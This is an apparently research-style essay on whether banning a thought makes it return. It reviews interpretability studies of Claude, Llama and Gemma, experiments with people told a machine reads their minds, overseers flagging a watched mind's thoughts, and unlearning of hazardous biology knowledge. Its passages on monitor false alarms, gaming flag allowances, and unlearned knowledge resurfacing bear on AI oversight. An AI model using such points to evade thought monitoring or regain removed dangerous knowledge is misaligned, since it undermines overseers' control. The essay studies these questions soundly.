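The researchers also took scores from the last position only, with quite different results. At layer 3, the banned concept scored 0.67, compared with 0.37 for a concept the model had to include and 0.39 for one that nobody had mentioned. These scores alone don't establish a full white bear effect, because the last position is closer to the concept's name in the ban. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the name, while "Include white bear in the description" continues for three more words. In the middle and later layers, the score for the banned concept fell, while the score for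 the included concept stayed high.

Bans that describe their target without naming it are a better test. One forbids the model to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". With such bans, the score for the white bear and the other concepts, averaged over Llama's layers, was 0.55, compared with 0.14 with no mention of the concept and 0.77 with an instruction to include it. The scores for Mistral-7B (0.46) and Gemma-7B-IT (0.54) also fell between the two extremes. So the concept is present in the models' activity even when the ban only describes it. A description without a ban might have the same effect, but the researchers didn't test one.

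They had expected the model to pay more attention to the words for a concept when told to avoid it than when told to include it. On average, it paid slightly less. Some attention heads did attend more to the banned words, and the ten with the largest increases were all in layers 8 to 15. Mann and colleagues found the most influential heads in a related Llama model in a similar range of layers, but nobody has checked whether they are the same heads.

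The models' texts are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama used the banned word in none of the texts analyzed, but the researchers had excluded texts that broke the ban. That left 375 texts, compared with 408 in the conditions without exclusions. If all 33 missing texts contained the word, the true rate was about 8 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent for prompts that never mentioned the concept.

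Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the banned concept leaked into the text indirectly, but this result depends on the comparison. On a measure of similarity in meaning, text written under the ban was 0.012 closer to the concept than text written with no ban. An instruction to include the concept raised the similarity by 0.120, ten times as much. But text written under the ban was about 0.012 further from the concept than text written under an unrelated ban. The unrelated ban seems the fairer comparison, because it shows what any prohibition does to a model's writing, and against it the text shows no leak.

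### Copying a sentence while not thinking of aquariums

These bans only covered what the models wrote. The white bear instruction to people is stricter, because it forbids the thought.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The sentence was the same in both cases, so any difference in a model's activity had to come from the instruction.

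Lindsey first recorded the model's activity when asked to talk about aquariums and subtracted its average activity for other words. This gave a pattern *v* for aquariums. For each word of the copied sentence, the strength of the thought was then

cos(*h*, *v*) = (*h* · *v*) / (|*h*| |*v*|),

where *h* is the model's activity at that point. The result is 1 if the activity points in exactly the same direction as the pattern, and 0 if the two are unrelated. For a baseline, Lindsey used the patterns for words that nobody had mentioned.

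All nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to. Even when told not to, most models still represented aquariums above the baseline. In the newest models this representation faded before the last layer, which determines the next word, while in the Claude 3 models it lasted to the end. The newer models could therefore represent aquariums without being about to mention them. But they didn't have better control overall, since the gap between "think" and "don't think" was usually larger in the older models.

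Promising the models a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as instructing them to. In sentences such as "I don't often think about aquariums", the "don't" made little or no difference compared with the positive versions. The models were therefore responding to the request in the prompt, not just to a "don't" near the word "aquariums".

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tried a similar task on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google that accepts pictures and text. The model saw a picture of one object and wrote "This is a photo of a" followed by the object's name. While writing, it was told to imagine a different object, told not to think about that object, or given no extra task. The researchers repeated this with 150 objects.

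In layers 37 to 61, "imagine" produced a stronger representation than "do not think" for 95 to 99 percent of the objects. For objects that the prompt didn't mention, the figure was 35 to 59 percent, roughly chance level. When the researchers used patterns taken from the model's activity while it processed pictures, "imagine" produced the stronger representation for 85 to 93 percent of objects in layers 37 to 53. An instruction about an object therefore affects some of the same patterns as a picture of it.

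This shows that the model distinguishes between the two instructions, and that the control Lindsey found isn't limited to Claude or to text. It can't show by itself whether a ban backfires, because both instructions named the object and no prompt named it without an instruction.

### "Forbidden" and "irrelevant"

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, included the missing comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They too had Claude copy a sentence, but they used the company's method for listing the words a model is ready to produce, whether or not it writes them. To find the pattern of activity for each word, they calculated how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the chance of the model producing that word, and averaged the results over a thousand passages of text. The list ranks words by how strongly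 their patterns are present at a given moment.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list at several layers. When it had to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven", but neither task showed in the copied sentence.

The researchers then tested five to eight wordings of each kind of instruction on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They counted how often the target topped the list at any layer and any point in the sentence.

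| Wording | Example | How often the target came top |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | None | Almost never |
| Irrelevant | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a bare mention |
| Forbidden | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as a bare mention |
| Bare mention | X appears with no instruction attached | On most trials |
| Concentrate | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more than a bare mention |

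The same order held for a mental arithmetic task, but not for a harder task in which the model had to count the characters in a line.

This is persistence, almost exactly as in the imaginary dieter's case. Gurnee and colleagues call their result a "white bear" effect because the target came up more often when the model was told not to think of it than when nobody mentioned it. By that standard, mentioning the target without forbidding it also produced a "white bear" effect.

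The way of counting may hide a stronger effect. A target counts if it ranks first even once, and a bare mention already achieves this on most trials, so a ban has little room to raise the score. If a mention brought the target to the top once in a sentence and a ban brought it there five times, both trials would score the same. A measure of how strongly and how often the target was active, like Lindsey's average over the sentence, would better detect immediate enhancement.

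The low rate for "irrelevant" is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a model can keep out a concept even when the prompt names it. The difference between the two instructions has at least three possible explanations. A ban may give the model something to check for, as Wegner's theory proposes for people, while an irrelevant subject needs no checking. Or the model may have learned the difference from its training text, in which "whatever you do, don't think about elephants" is usually followed by elephants, while a subject called irrelevant tends not to come up again. The phrase "whatever you do" is also more emphatic than "irrelevant to this task", and emphasis alone might keep a concept active.

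A calmer instruction, such as "there is no need to think about X", would test the last explanation. Wallaert and colleagues tried something similar with people by adding permission to fail, which roughly halved the number of white-bear thoughts under cognitive load. The dieter's equivalent of the model's result would be a friend telling him that cake has nothing to do with catching the bus, but experiments on Claude can't show whether that would work on him.

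A concept can also drop off the list of ready words while the model still represents it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the patterns behind the list never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity. In another test, they showed Claude code written in JavaScript and asked it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the list, but a probe of the remaining activity barely changed, though it responded strongly to real Python code. Instructions therefore seem to control what the model is ready to talk about more than everything it represents. The word "irrelevant" may likewise remove a target from the list while leaving other traces of it in place.

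### "Damn"

The list sometimes included other words along with the forbidden thought. When Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence about the painting while trying not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, the list included both "bridge" and "damn".

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 40 concepts, 30 of them famous names. They also tested the *base model*, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 trained to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant. Both versions copied every sentence perfectly. The table shows how often each kind of word reached the top five anywhere in the sentence.

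| Words | Assistant, told not to think of X | Base model, told not to think of X | Either, told to think of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| "Damn" | 82% | 30% | 0% |

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the assistant notices its own lapses, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown that a lapse causes words like "damn". The ban alone might prompt them, because "Don't think about it" is a well-known set-up for failure and a model could have learned that "damn" fits that kind of story.

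These 40 concepts can't settle the question because the target reached the top five on nearly every trial, leaving hardly any successes to compare with the lapses. A better experiment would use wording that suppresses the target about half the time. If "damn" appeared mostly when the target had come up, and a word or two after it, the model would probably be detecting the lapse. If "damn" appeared equally often on successful trials, it would be a reaction to the instruction.

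The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. In their account, a conscious system should also monitor itself, which includes detecting its own errors. They had asked for tests of this in Claude, and in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) they describe the appearance of "damn" after a failure to suppress a thought as "something similar". The experiment does not establish that "damn" came after the failure, so their description goes beyond the evidence.

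Their other point about control is stronger. People's answers can be influenced by something they haven't consciously noticed, but they seem to need to be aware of it to avoid it deliberately. Psychologists therefore use deliberate avoidance to test conscious control. At their suggestion, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Claude can do this, but it failed more often when the researchers removed "France" from its early processing.

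An active representation of France may be part of how the model avoids saying "France". If that representation persists after the instruction "do not mention France", it might be a sign that the model is obeying. An instruction not to *think* about France would then forbid the representation the model uses to comply, much as a plan not to think of a white bear includes the thought of a white bear.

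### Testing a model for rebound

These experiments show that a concept can stay active in a model despite a ban, but none gives good evidence that banning a concept makes it more active than mentioning it does. This persistence is a weaker effect than the immediate enhancement that Wegner expected in people under mental load.

The five designs also don't test rebound, although Mann and colleagues use the word, because the ban remains in force until the measurements end. A test would be easy to set up. The model could be told to copy one sentence while not thinking about aquariums, then told that it may think about anything and asked to copy a second sentence. In a parallel conversation, a passing remark about aquariums would replace the ban. The model would show rebound if its representation of aquariums were more active during the second sentence in the conversation with the ban than in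 the one with the remark.

The result would still need careful interpretation, because a model's past doesn't fade as a person's does. Dehaene and Naccache point out that everything earlier in a conversation remains equally available to the model's attention. The concept of aquariums might be active during the second sentence only because the model's attention heads were still drawing on the words of the ban. To check, an experimenter could block those words from the model's attention once the ban was over. Any extra activity that remained would have to come from what the ban had changed while the model was copying the first sentence. That would be closer to the leftover priming that Wegner's theory requires.

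The results might not apply to the best current systems. Most of the open models tested are small, several are years old, and the newest Claude in the suppression tests is Opus 4.5. Stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.8 exist, but it is hard to guess how they would do. In the tests by Gurnee and colleagues, larger models tended to be better at bringing a concept to mind on request, but the gap between "think" and "don't think" tended to shrink in Lindsey's newer models.

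A fair test of Wegner's theory would also need a load that competes with suppression for the same resources, which a longer prompt may not do. Gurnee and colleagues came close to this when they asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2 during the same sentence. Claude's activity usually contained both somewhere in the sentence, but the answer appeared on 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when Claude had only the calculation to do. When either the fruit or the answer was present at a given word, the other was present too only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent expected by chance.

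None of these studies combined arithmetic with an instruction not to think of something. If Claude suppresses thoughts the way Wegner's theory says people do, doing arithmetic should make it think more about aquariums when told not to. But if a calculation displaces other concepts at the words where Claude performs it, the arithmetic might make the concept of aquariums less active.

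## Whether a scanned human mind would suffer rebound

Claude isn't a copy of anyone, so experiments on people can only suggest what to look for in it. They are a better guide to a brain emulation, because of a simple argument:

1. Whatever makes a forbidden thought return in a person depends on how the processes in that person's brain are organised.
2. A brain emulation reproduces that organisation.
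3. So an emulation has whatever rebound its original had.

If a particular dieter can stop thinking about cake without any after-effect, so can his scanned copy, and all the doubts about the human evidence apply to the copy too. But the argument doesn't depend on which theory of rebound is right. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, point out that engineers would need to know a piece of brain's parts, its connections and the rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but not why it is organised as it is. They could therefore copy rebound without knowing what causes it, or even whether it exists.

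A mind under a permanent ban might rebound only when it stopped trying to suppress the thought, so its main problem would be immediate enhancement. The argument applies to both effects, but it remains an inference from experiments on people because nobody can yet test it on an emulation.

### What besides the brain might matter

Some causes of rebound may lie outside the brain. According to negative cueing, the dieter thinks of cake again because he sees the lamp he used as a distraction. A copy of him in a bare virtual room would have fewer such reminders, and a copy confined to a furnished one might have more. Resentment of a ban may also depend partly on the body, through a racing heart or stress hormones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that simulating the brain and some parts of the body is enough for an emulation to behave accurately. Even if they are right, the copy inherits a tendency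 to rebound, and how often the forbidden thought returns will depend on the copy's surroundings and experiences.

Whether the copy would *suffer* is a separate question. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish reproducing a brain's activity and behaviour from producing the conscious experience that goes with them. An overseer could find thoughts of cake throughout an emulation's records whether or not the emulation experienced any of them.

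### How detailed the copy must be

Sandberg and Bostrom call a program a *simulation* if it only produces the right outward results, and an *emulation* if it also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. A model trained on the dieter's diary might likewise complain that it couldn't stop thinking about cake just because he often complained of this, which would be no evidence of rebound. A faithful emulation's complaint would have the same causes as his.

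An emulation can leave out fine detail if the larger processes don't depend on it, much as a program that imitates an old computer can ignore the electric currents in that computer's chips. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, experts were informally polled on how much detail a brain emulation would need. Most thought it would need at least the firing of each neuron and the changing state of its connections, and perhaps also the chemical concentrations inside each neuron. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that even the states of individual protein complexes might matter at first. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question as unresolved.

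An emulation could easily get rebound wrong, because rebound is a small effect that may depend on timing. In the invented example of the dieter, it nearly vanished when the boost from monitoring faded within seconds instead of minutes. An emulation of the dieter that got only this timing wrong might recognise his friends and laugh at his jokes, but never rebound. It could still meet Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating an individual, which is that the copy's activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's.

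What an emulation has to get right depends on the cause of rebound.

| If rebound comes from | The emulation must reproduce |
|---|---|
| Priming left over from monitoring | How long an idea stays active after something primes it |
| Negative cueing | The ability to form new associations within minutes |
| Motivational inference | The conclusions a person draws from his own struggles |
| Reactance | Resentment, probably including some of the chemistry of mood |

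A perfect emulation would by definition copy the organisation relevant to rebound, but any that engineers might build may not. If they built one, they could test it better than psychologists can test a person. They could start two copies from the same saved state, forbid one to think about cake and only mention cake to the other, so that neither boredom nor differences between people could explain the result.

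### Brain emulation in late 2026

No existing model could be tested this way. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly that walked and groomed itself under the control of a model of 139,255 neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the model as lacking *plasticity*, meaning that the connections between its neurons cannot change, so it cannot form memories. Negative cueing would therefore be impossible for it, and a fly could not be instructed to suppress a thought in any case.

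In September, researchers at the Janelia campus, Google and their partners presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026) illustrate it in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. The map covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games.

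The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly. He explains that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't go all the way from sensing to acting. A wiring map shows how many connections link two neurons, but not exactly how strong or fast those connections are. One well-known fly model from 2024 gave every neuron the same settings and scaled every connection by a single number, which its makers found by trial and error. It still reproduced some simple behaviours, but a model would need more accurate settings to reproduce an effect that depends on how long one idea stays active. Flies are also an easy case, because their wiring is similar from one fly to the next, while the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning.

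Emulating a human brain is much further off. The largest piece that Zanichelli and colleagues list as mapped down to individual connections is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain exist, but they greatly simplify the biology and were built to test what computers can handle. A Stanford initiative plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A model that learned to predict brain recordings would count as an emulation only if it also reproduced what causes them.

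### Why reading a mind doesn't change it

If someone did make an emulation, an overseer could read its thoughts without making any of them more likely. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system as a state that changes according to a rule. In slightly different notation, this is

*x*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*I*(*t*), *x*(*t*)),

where *x* is the state of the mind, *I* is the input it receives and *F* is the rule. An overseer takes a copy of *x*(*t*) and calculates a score for "cake". The score appears nowhere in the equation, so the next state is the same whether or not anyone calculates it. The overseer's detector does contain a representation of cake, but in a different program, where it can't prime anything in the dieter's copy. This is true even if the detector picks up traces that the mind itself doesn't notice, as decoders seem to have done in human brains.

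The score starts to matter if it affects the input. A fine is an input, and so is a warning, or a rumour that somebody has been fined. For any of these to make the forbidden thought more frequent, several things have to happen:

1. The mind learns that an overseer is reading its thoughts, and which thought is forbidden.
2. It believes that the thought will bring a penalty, and it cares about the penalty.
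3. It starts checking itself for the thought and trying to suppress it.
4. The checking brings the thought to mind more often.
5. The overseer flags those thoughts too, and fear of the penalties makes the mind check harder.

### People who believed a machine could read their minds

Psychologists have tested parts of this chain by lying to volunteers about an *EEG*, a machine that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In *Thought-action fusion as a causal factor in the development of intrusions*, Merckelbach, Spaan and colleagues (1999) told 19 people that the machine could pick up the word "apple", and that thinking of it could give another person an electric shock. After 15 minutes in the laboratory, these people reported more thoughts of apples than 26 controls did. They also found the thoughts more unpleasant and resisted them more.

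*Clarifying the thought-action fusion bias in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Hezel, Stewart and colleagues) says the controls were also told not to think of an apple. If so, the increase came from the feared consequence and not from the ban. But the people who feared giving shocks could prevent each one by pressing a button within a couple of seconds of the thought, which they did about half the time. This gave them a practical reason to watch for thoughts of apples, which the controls didn't have. *An Experimental Manipulation of Thought-Action Fusion in Children* (Peterkin, 2012) adds that nobody checked whether the people warned about shocks believed the story.

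Myers and Wells (2013), in *An experimental manipulation of metacognition*, ran a cleaner version with 64 students, half with many obsessional symptoms and half with few. The researchers told all of them that the EEG could detect thoughts about drinking. They told some students that such thoughts might set off an unpleasant noise, and the rest that they might hear the noise whatever they thought. Everyone therefore believed a machine was reading their thoughts, but only the first of these groups had a reason to fear it. The researchers didn't tell anyone to suppress thoughts. InThinking's *Myers and Wells (2013)*, a teaching page about the experiment, gives the average number of intrusive thoughts in four minutes.

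| Students | Noise unrelated to thoughts | Noise as a penalty for thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Many obsessional symptoms | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Few obsessional symptoms | 5.0 | 5.75 |

The threat made students in both rows try harder to control their thoughts, but it clearly increased the number of thoughts only among the more obsessional students. Part of that doubling could be due to an unusually low count in the comparison group. The more obsessional students who faced no penalty had the fewest thoughts of any group, and each group had only about 16 students.

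The least certain step in the argument is therefore the one from checking for forbidden thoughts to having more of them. A penalty does seem to make people try to control their thoughts. Whether this backfires probably depends on the person and what else they are doing, since people with attention to spare usually suppress a thought quite well. The women hiding an eating disorder in Smart and Wegner's interviews likewise showed a clear increase in intrusive thoughts in only one of the two studies.

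Whether people try to control their thoughts may depend less on believing that a machine responds to them than on being warned that they could do harm. Peterkin gave 100 children a helmet and asked them to turn pictures on a computer screen red by thinking. Half saw the pictures turn red, and became more convinced that their thoughts could affect the computer. She then warned all the children that strong thoughts might damage it. Children in both groups tried to control their thoughts, and those who had seen the pictures change did so no more than the others. Peterkin didn't forbid any particular thought, so her experiment helps explain why people start checking their thoughts but doesn't test whether checking backfires.

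Many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder believe that having a thought can make something bad happen, or is as wrong as acting on it. Psychologists call this *thought-action fusion*. In *Relationships between thought-action fusion, thought suppression, and obsessive-compulsive symptoms*, Rassin, Muris and colleagues (2000) used questionnaires from 173 students to fit a model in which such beliefs lead to suppression, and suppression leads to symptoms. The students were surveyed only once, so the data can't establish that order. A therapist can tell a human patient that his thoughts don't hurt anyone, but couldn't honestly tell a watched emulation that its thoughts have no consequences, because the overseer would have attached consequences to them.

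How bad things get depends on whether penalties feed back into more checking. Suppose each flagged thought provokes *g* further ones on average. One initial thought then leads to a total of

1 / (1 − *g*).

With *g* at 0.2, the total is 1.25 thoughts, and at 0.5 it is 2. At 1 or above, the thoughts never die away. Nobody has measured *g*. In the 1987 experiment, students who were trying not to think of a white bear reported thinking of it less often as the minutes passed, which isn't what a runaway loop would produce. But they faced no penalty for thinking of it.

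### 1,300 flagged thoughts a day

The students in that experiment gave an average of 6.78 signs of a white bear in five minutes while doing their best not to think of one. If an emulation complied equally well, and an overseer flagged every sign for a 16-hour waking day, the total would be

(6.78 / 5) × 60 × 16 ≈ 1,300.

The five-minute rate is not a forecast for a whole day. The students sat alone with nothing else to do, thinking aloud beside a bell that reminded them of the bear. Nobody has tested people this way for 16 hours, and the rate was already falling within the five minutes. If it halved every hour, the day's total would be about 117. People with real secrets, which should be harder to forget than white bears, recalled thinking of each one only a few times a month. They had surely forgotten many other occasions, but not as many as a thousand a day.

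Other assumptions push the number up. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Flags |
|---|---|
| The 1987 rate continues all day | 1,300 |
| The rate halves every hour | 117 |
| The mind is under a heavy cognitive load all day | 2,450 |
| The mind runs ten times faster than a human brain | 13,000 per calendar day |
| The overseer checks once a second and finds a trace a tenth of the time | 5,760 |
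| The mind never has the thought, but 1 percent of those checks are false alarms | 576 |

The figure for load is based on the near-doubling that Wallaert and colleagues found under a plain ban. It holds only if a load would have the same effect all day, which is doubtful. The emulation would live through ten days while its overseer lived through one, with 1,300 flags in each of the ten, so the figure for speed doesn't mean that it has a harder time. But under a rule such as "no more than 2,000 flags a day", it would be within the limit if the overseer counted the emulation's days and far over it if the overseer counted their own.

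The last two rows depend more on the detector than on the mind. A trace that lasted ten seconds would count ten times, although a person might have noticed one thought or none. Checking 57,600 times a day would produce hundreds of false alarms even if the detector were right 99 percent of the time. An overseer could not tell from the total alone whether a mind was struggling with the ban or had forgotten it.

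### Penalising thoughts that the ban provokes

Suppose the overseer fines the dieter's copy for every thought of cake, and some of those thoughts come only because of the ban. This seems unfair in a way that fining him for stealing a cake would not, because trying harder to obey may not help him and the overseer helped cause the offence. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. If a similar principle applies to emulated people, a penalty that would be unfair to the dieter is also unfair to his copy.

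Flagged thoughts are also poor evidence of disobedience. In 1987, students trying to think of the bear averaged 19.22 signs of doing so in five minutes, about three times as many as when they were trying not to. If thoughts arrived at random at these rates, an obedient person would think of the bear at least once in 74 percent of minutes, and a person deliberately thinking of it would do so in 98 percent. The deliberate thinker is therefore only 1.3 times as likely to produce a flag in a given minute. Counting flags over a longer period separates the two better, but only if the overseer knows how many to expect from someone who is obeying.

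An overseer could make allowance for the thoughts its ban provokes by penalising only those above a set number. An allowance based on the average would be hardest on the people with the most intrusive thoughts. If it were 5.75 thoughts in four minutes, the average for the less obsessional students under threat, a mind like those of the more obsessional students would exceed it by about 180 thoughts in a 16-hour day without having done anything wrong.

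The overseer could instead set a personal allowance by imposing the ban on a second copy of the same mind and counting its forbidden thoughts without penalising them. This count would leave out any thoughts caused by fear of the penalty. If the second copy knew the purpose of the test, it could also think about cake as much as possible to get the other copy a larger allowance.

Discounting forbidden thoughts by kind seems fairer than discounting them by number. In the 1987 recordings, unwanted thoughts of the bear were brief interruptions, while deliberate ones were mostly part of longer stories. An overseer worried about a bank robbery needs to catch planning, and has little reason to penalise a flash of the word "bank". Discounting such flashes would remove most of the unfairness, provided the detector could distinguish them from planning. But the mind would also have to know about the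 discount and trust it. Otherwise it would have as much reason as before to fear each passing thought and keep checking for the next.

### Minds that aren't copies of brains

The argument that a scanned mind would inherit rebound from the original person doesn't apply to a language model, which isn't a copy of a particular person's mind. How far it applies to an artificial mind that shares only part of the brain's organisation depends on whether that part makes thoughts return.

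An artificial mind might also rebound for other reasons. Any mind that has to keep itself from thinking a thought needs some way to recognise it, and recognising it may activate it. A brain probably uses some of the same machinery for both, but the designers of an artificial mind could separate them. A language model could also learn to rebound from its training text, which contains many stories about people who can't stop thinking of elephants. Like the model trained on the dieter's diary, it would then show the outward signs of rebound, but perhaps without the same causes. So far, experiments on language models have found persistence but no good evidence of anything stronger.

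Penalties may work differently too. A developer who penalises a language model's thoughts during training changes the rule *F*, not the input, and the training can have an effect even if the model neither knows about the penalty nor fears it. So the chain from fear to self-checking may have no counterpart in this kind of training. A warning in the prompt, though, is an input, as it would be for an emulation. Researchers could try Myers and Wells's design on a language model by telling it in one conversation that an overseer will penalise any thought of water, and in another that the overseer can see such thoughts but will penalise at random. If water were more active in the first conversation, the threat would have made the difference, since both prompts mention water and being watched.

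## Ways to remove the rebound from a digital mind, and their costs

Nobody can edit a brain emulation yet, but researchers already edit language models, and their results give some idea of the drawbacks of stopping a forbidden thought from returning. Every method faces the same difficulty, because a mind can reliably avoid a thought only if it, or something acting on its behalf, recognises the thought.

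This matters most when the mind needs the forbidden concept for its work. Suppose a digital mind answers questions for a public health agency. Its overseer forbids it to think about a certain pathogen, in case its knowledge helps someone build a weapon, but also expects it to refuse dangerous requests about that pathogen.

### Removing "France" from Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude needs a concept in order to avoid it. They gave it sentences that implied something without naming it, such as the one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. Then they asked it to name either the country described or a different one. They kept the 63 items on which Claude had at least an 85 percent chance of naming the implied concept when asked to, and at most a 15 percent chance of naming it when asked for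 something else.

They then removed the pattern for the implied concept from either the earlier or the later part of the "workspace", the middle layers where Claude's unspoken words appear.

| Where they removed "France" | Asked to name the country | Asked to name a different country |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Says "France" | Seldom says "France" |
| Earlier workspace layers | Still says "France" | Says "France" about five times as often |
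| Later workspace layers | Says "France" less often | Says "France" even more rarely |

The later layers help prepare the words that Claude is about to write, so removing the "France" pattern from them makes Claude less likely to write the word, whatever the question. The earlier layers seem to hold the concept so that Claude knows what to avoid. Claude can still name France without the early pattern, perhaps because the prompt still mentions croissants and the Louvre and other activity can supply the answer. The patterns that Gurnee and colleagues remove carry only a small part of what a model represents about a concept.

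The experiment used only items on which Claude did very well, so almost any disturbance would have made it look worse. The control was an equally large change to the pattern for another concept of the same kind, such as a different country. This raised failures only slightly, so most of the increase in the main experiment came from losing the concept Claude was trying to avoid.

A fivefold increase can still leave failures uncommon. For example, a failure rate of 2 percent would rise to 10 percent. The experimenters also asked Claude only to avoid *saying* "France", not to avoid thinking about it. Still, the result suggests that a mind can need to think about something to obey a rule about it. The public health mind may have to think of the pathogen to keep its name out of an answer.

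Removing the concept only from the later layers reduced mentions without harming avoidance, but it would also make the mind less able to name the pathogen when a doctor needed a warning about it.

### Six remedies in the dieter's numbers

The invented figures for the dieter, who had 2 thoughts of cake a minute plus 1 from monitoring, show which part of the problem each remedy addresses. The table assumes that Wegner's theory is right and relies on three more guesses. The first is that without self-checking, distraction blocks 60 percent of the thoughts instead of 80, or 10 percent instead of 20 under load. The second is that an outside check works as well as the dieter's own, and the third is that a positive task cuts the thoughts added by monitoring from 1 a minute to 0.1.

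| Remedy | Attention free | Under load | Just after he stops trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Delete the concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off self-checking | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Move the check outside | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Add capacity, so load has no effect | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Replace the ban with a positive task | 0.42 | 1.68 | 2.1 |
| Drop the ban on thinking | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

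Deletion looks best only because the table leaves out everything else the mind might lose. Dropping the ban allows the most thoughts of cake when attention is free, but those thoughts no longer count as failures.

### Deleting the concept

Researchers have tried something like deletion in *machine unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some of its knowledge. This is difficult because related subjects share many of the same patterns in the model, rather than being stored separately like files on a disk.

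Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They used three methods to make two language models unlearn 100 different small sets of Wikipedia passages. For the harshest method, they also gave one model a multiple-choice quiz.

| Questions about | Right before unlearning | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearned passages | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Other passages on the same subject | 57.9% | 54.3% |
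| Passages on other subjects | 59.0% | 56.2% |

For every ten points of intended forgetting, the model lost about four points on related passages and three on unrelated ones. It still answered more than half the questions on the unlearned passages correctly, though some of those answers were probably guesses. The two gentler methods did less damage but also had much less effect on the passages they were meant to remove. With these methods, *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by at most 65 percent on those passages. With the harshest method, it rose to 5 times its original value in one model and nearly 13 times in the other.

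*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise found that the knowledge closest to the deleted material suffers most. For the public health mind, that would be knowledge of vaccines, symptoms and similar diseases. Unlearning works better when the target is separate from the mind's other knowledge, as with the biographies of invented authors that researchers often use as a test. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), the same methods severely damage performance on harmless related tasks when a subject has both good and bad uses.

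In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tested a case much like the pathogen example. They asked versions of an open language model dangerous questions about biology and ordinary questions about virology, and had other language models judge the answers.

| Version of the model | Dangerous questions refused | Dangerous questions answered with usable detail | Virology questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused |
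|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Unlearned, first method | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Unlearned, second method | 0% | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Trained to refuse | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Trained to refuse and to know the answer | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |

The unlearned models almost never refused a dangerous question. They usually gave a wrong answer, and some of the wrong answers still contained usable detail. The unchanged model hardly refused anything either, so the lack of refusals isn't evidence that unlearning removed the ability to recognise danger. The results show only that deleting knowledge doesn't teach a model to refuse. An overseer who wanted refusals would have to train them separately, in a model that now had less knowledge of what it was refusing.

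Deleted knowledge also tends to come back. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes models that regain unlearned knowledge when training resumes, even if the new material contains none of it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) explains that erasure leaves some of the knowledge behind, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when the model is compressed to save memory.

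In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network soon stopped producing the grammar rules that its new training left out. For some time afterwards, it could relearn most of them much faster than an untrained network could, but this advantage disappeared after longer training. So unlearning that stops early may work more like suppression than deletion. The return of the rules also looks a little like rebound, although it needed more training and nothing suggests that the network was checking itself for them.

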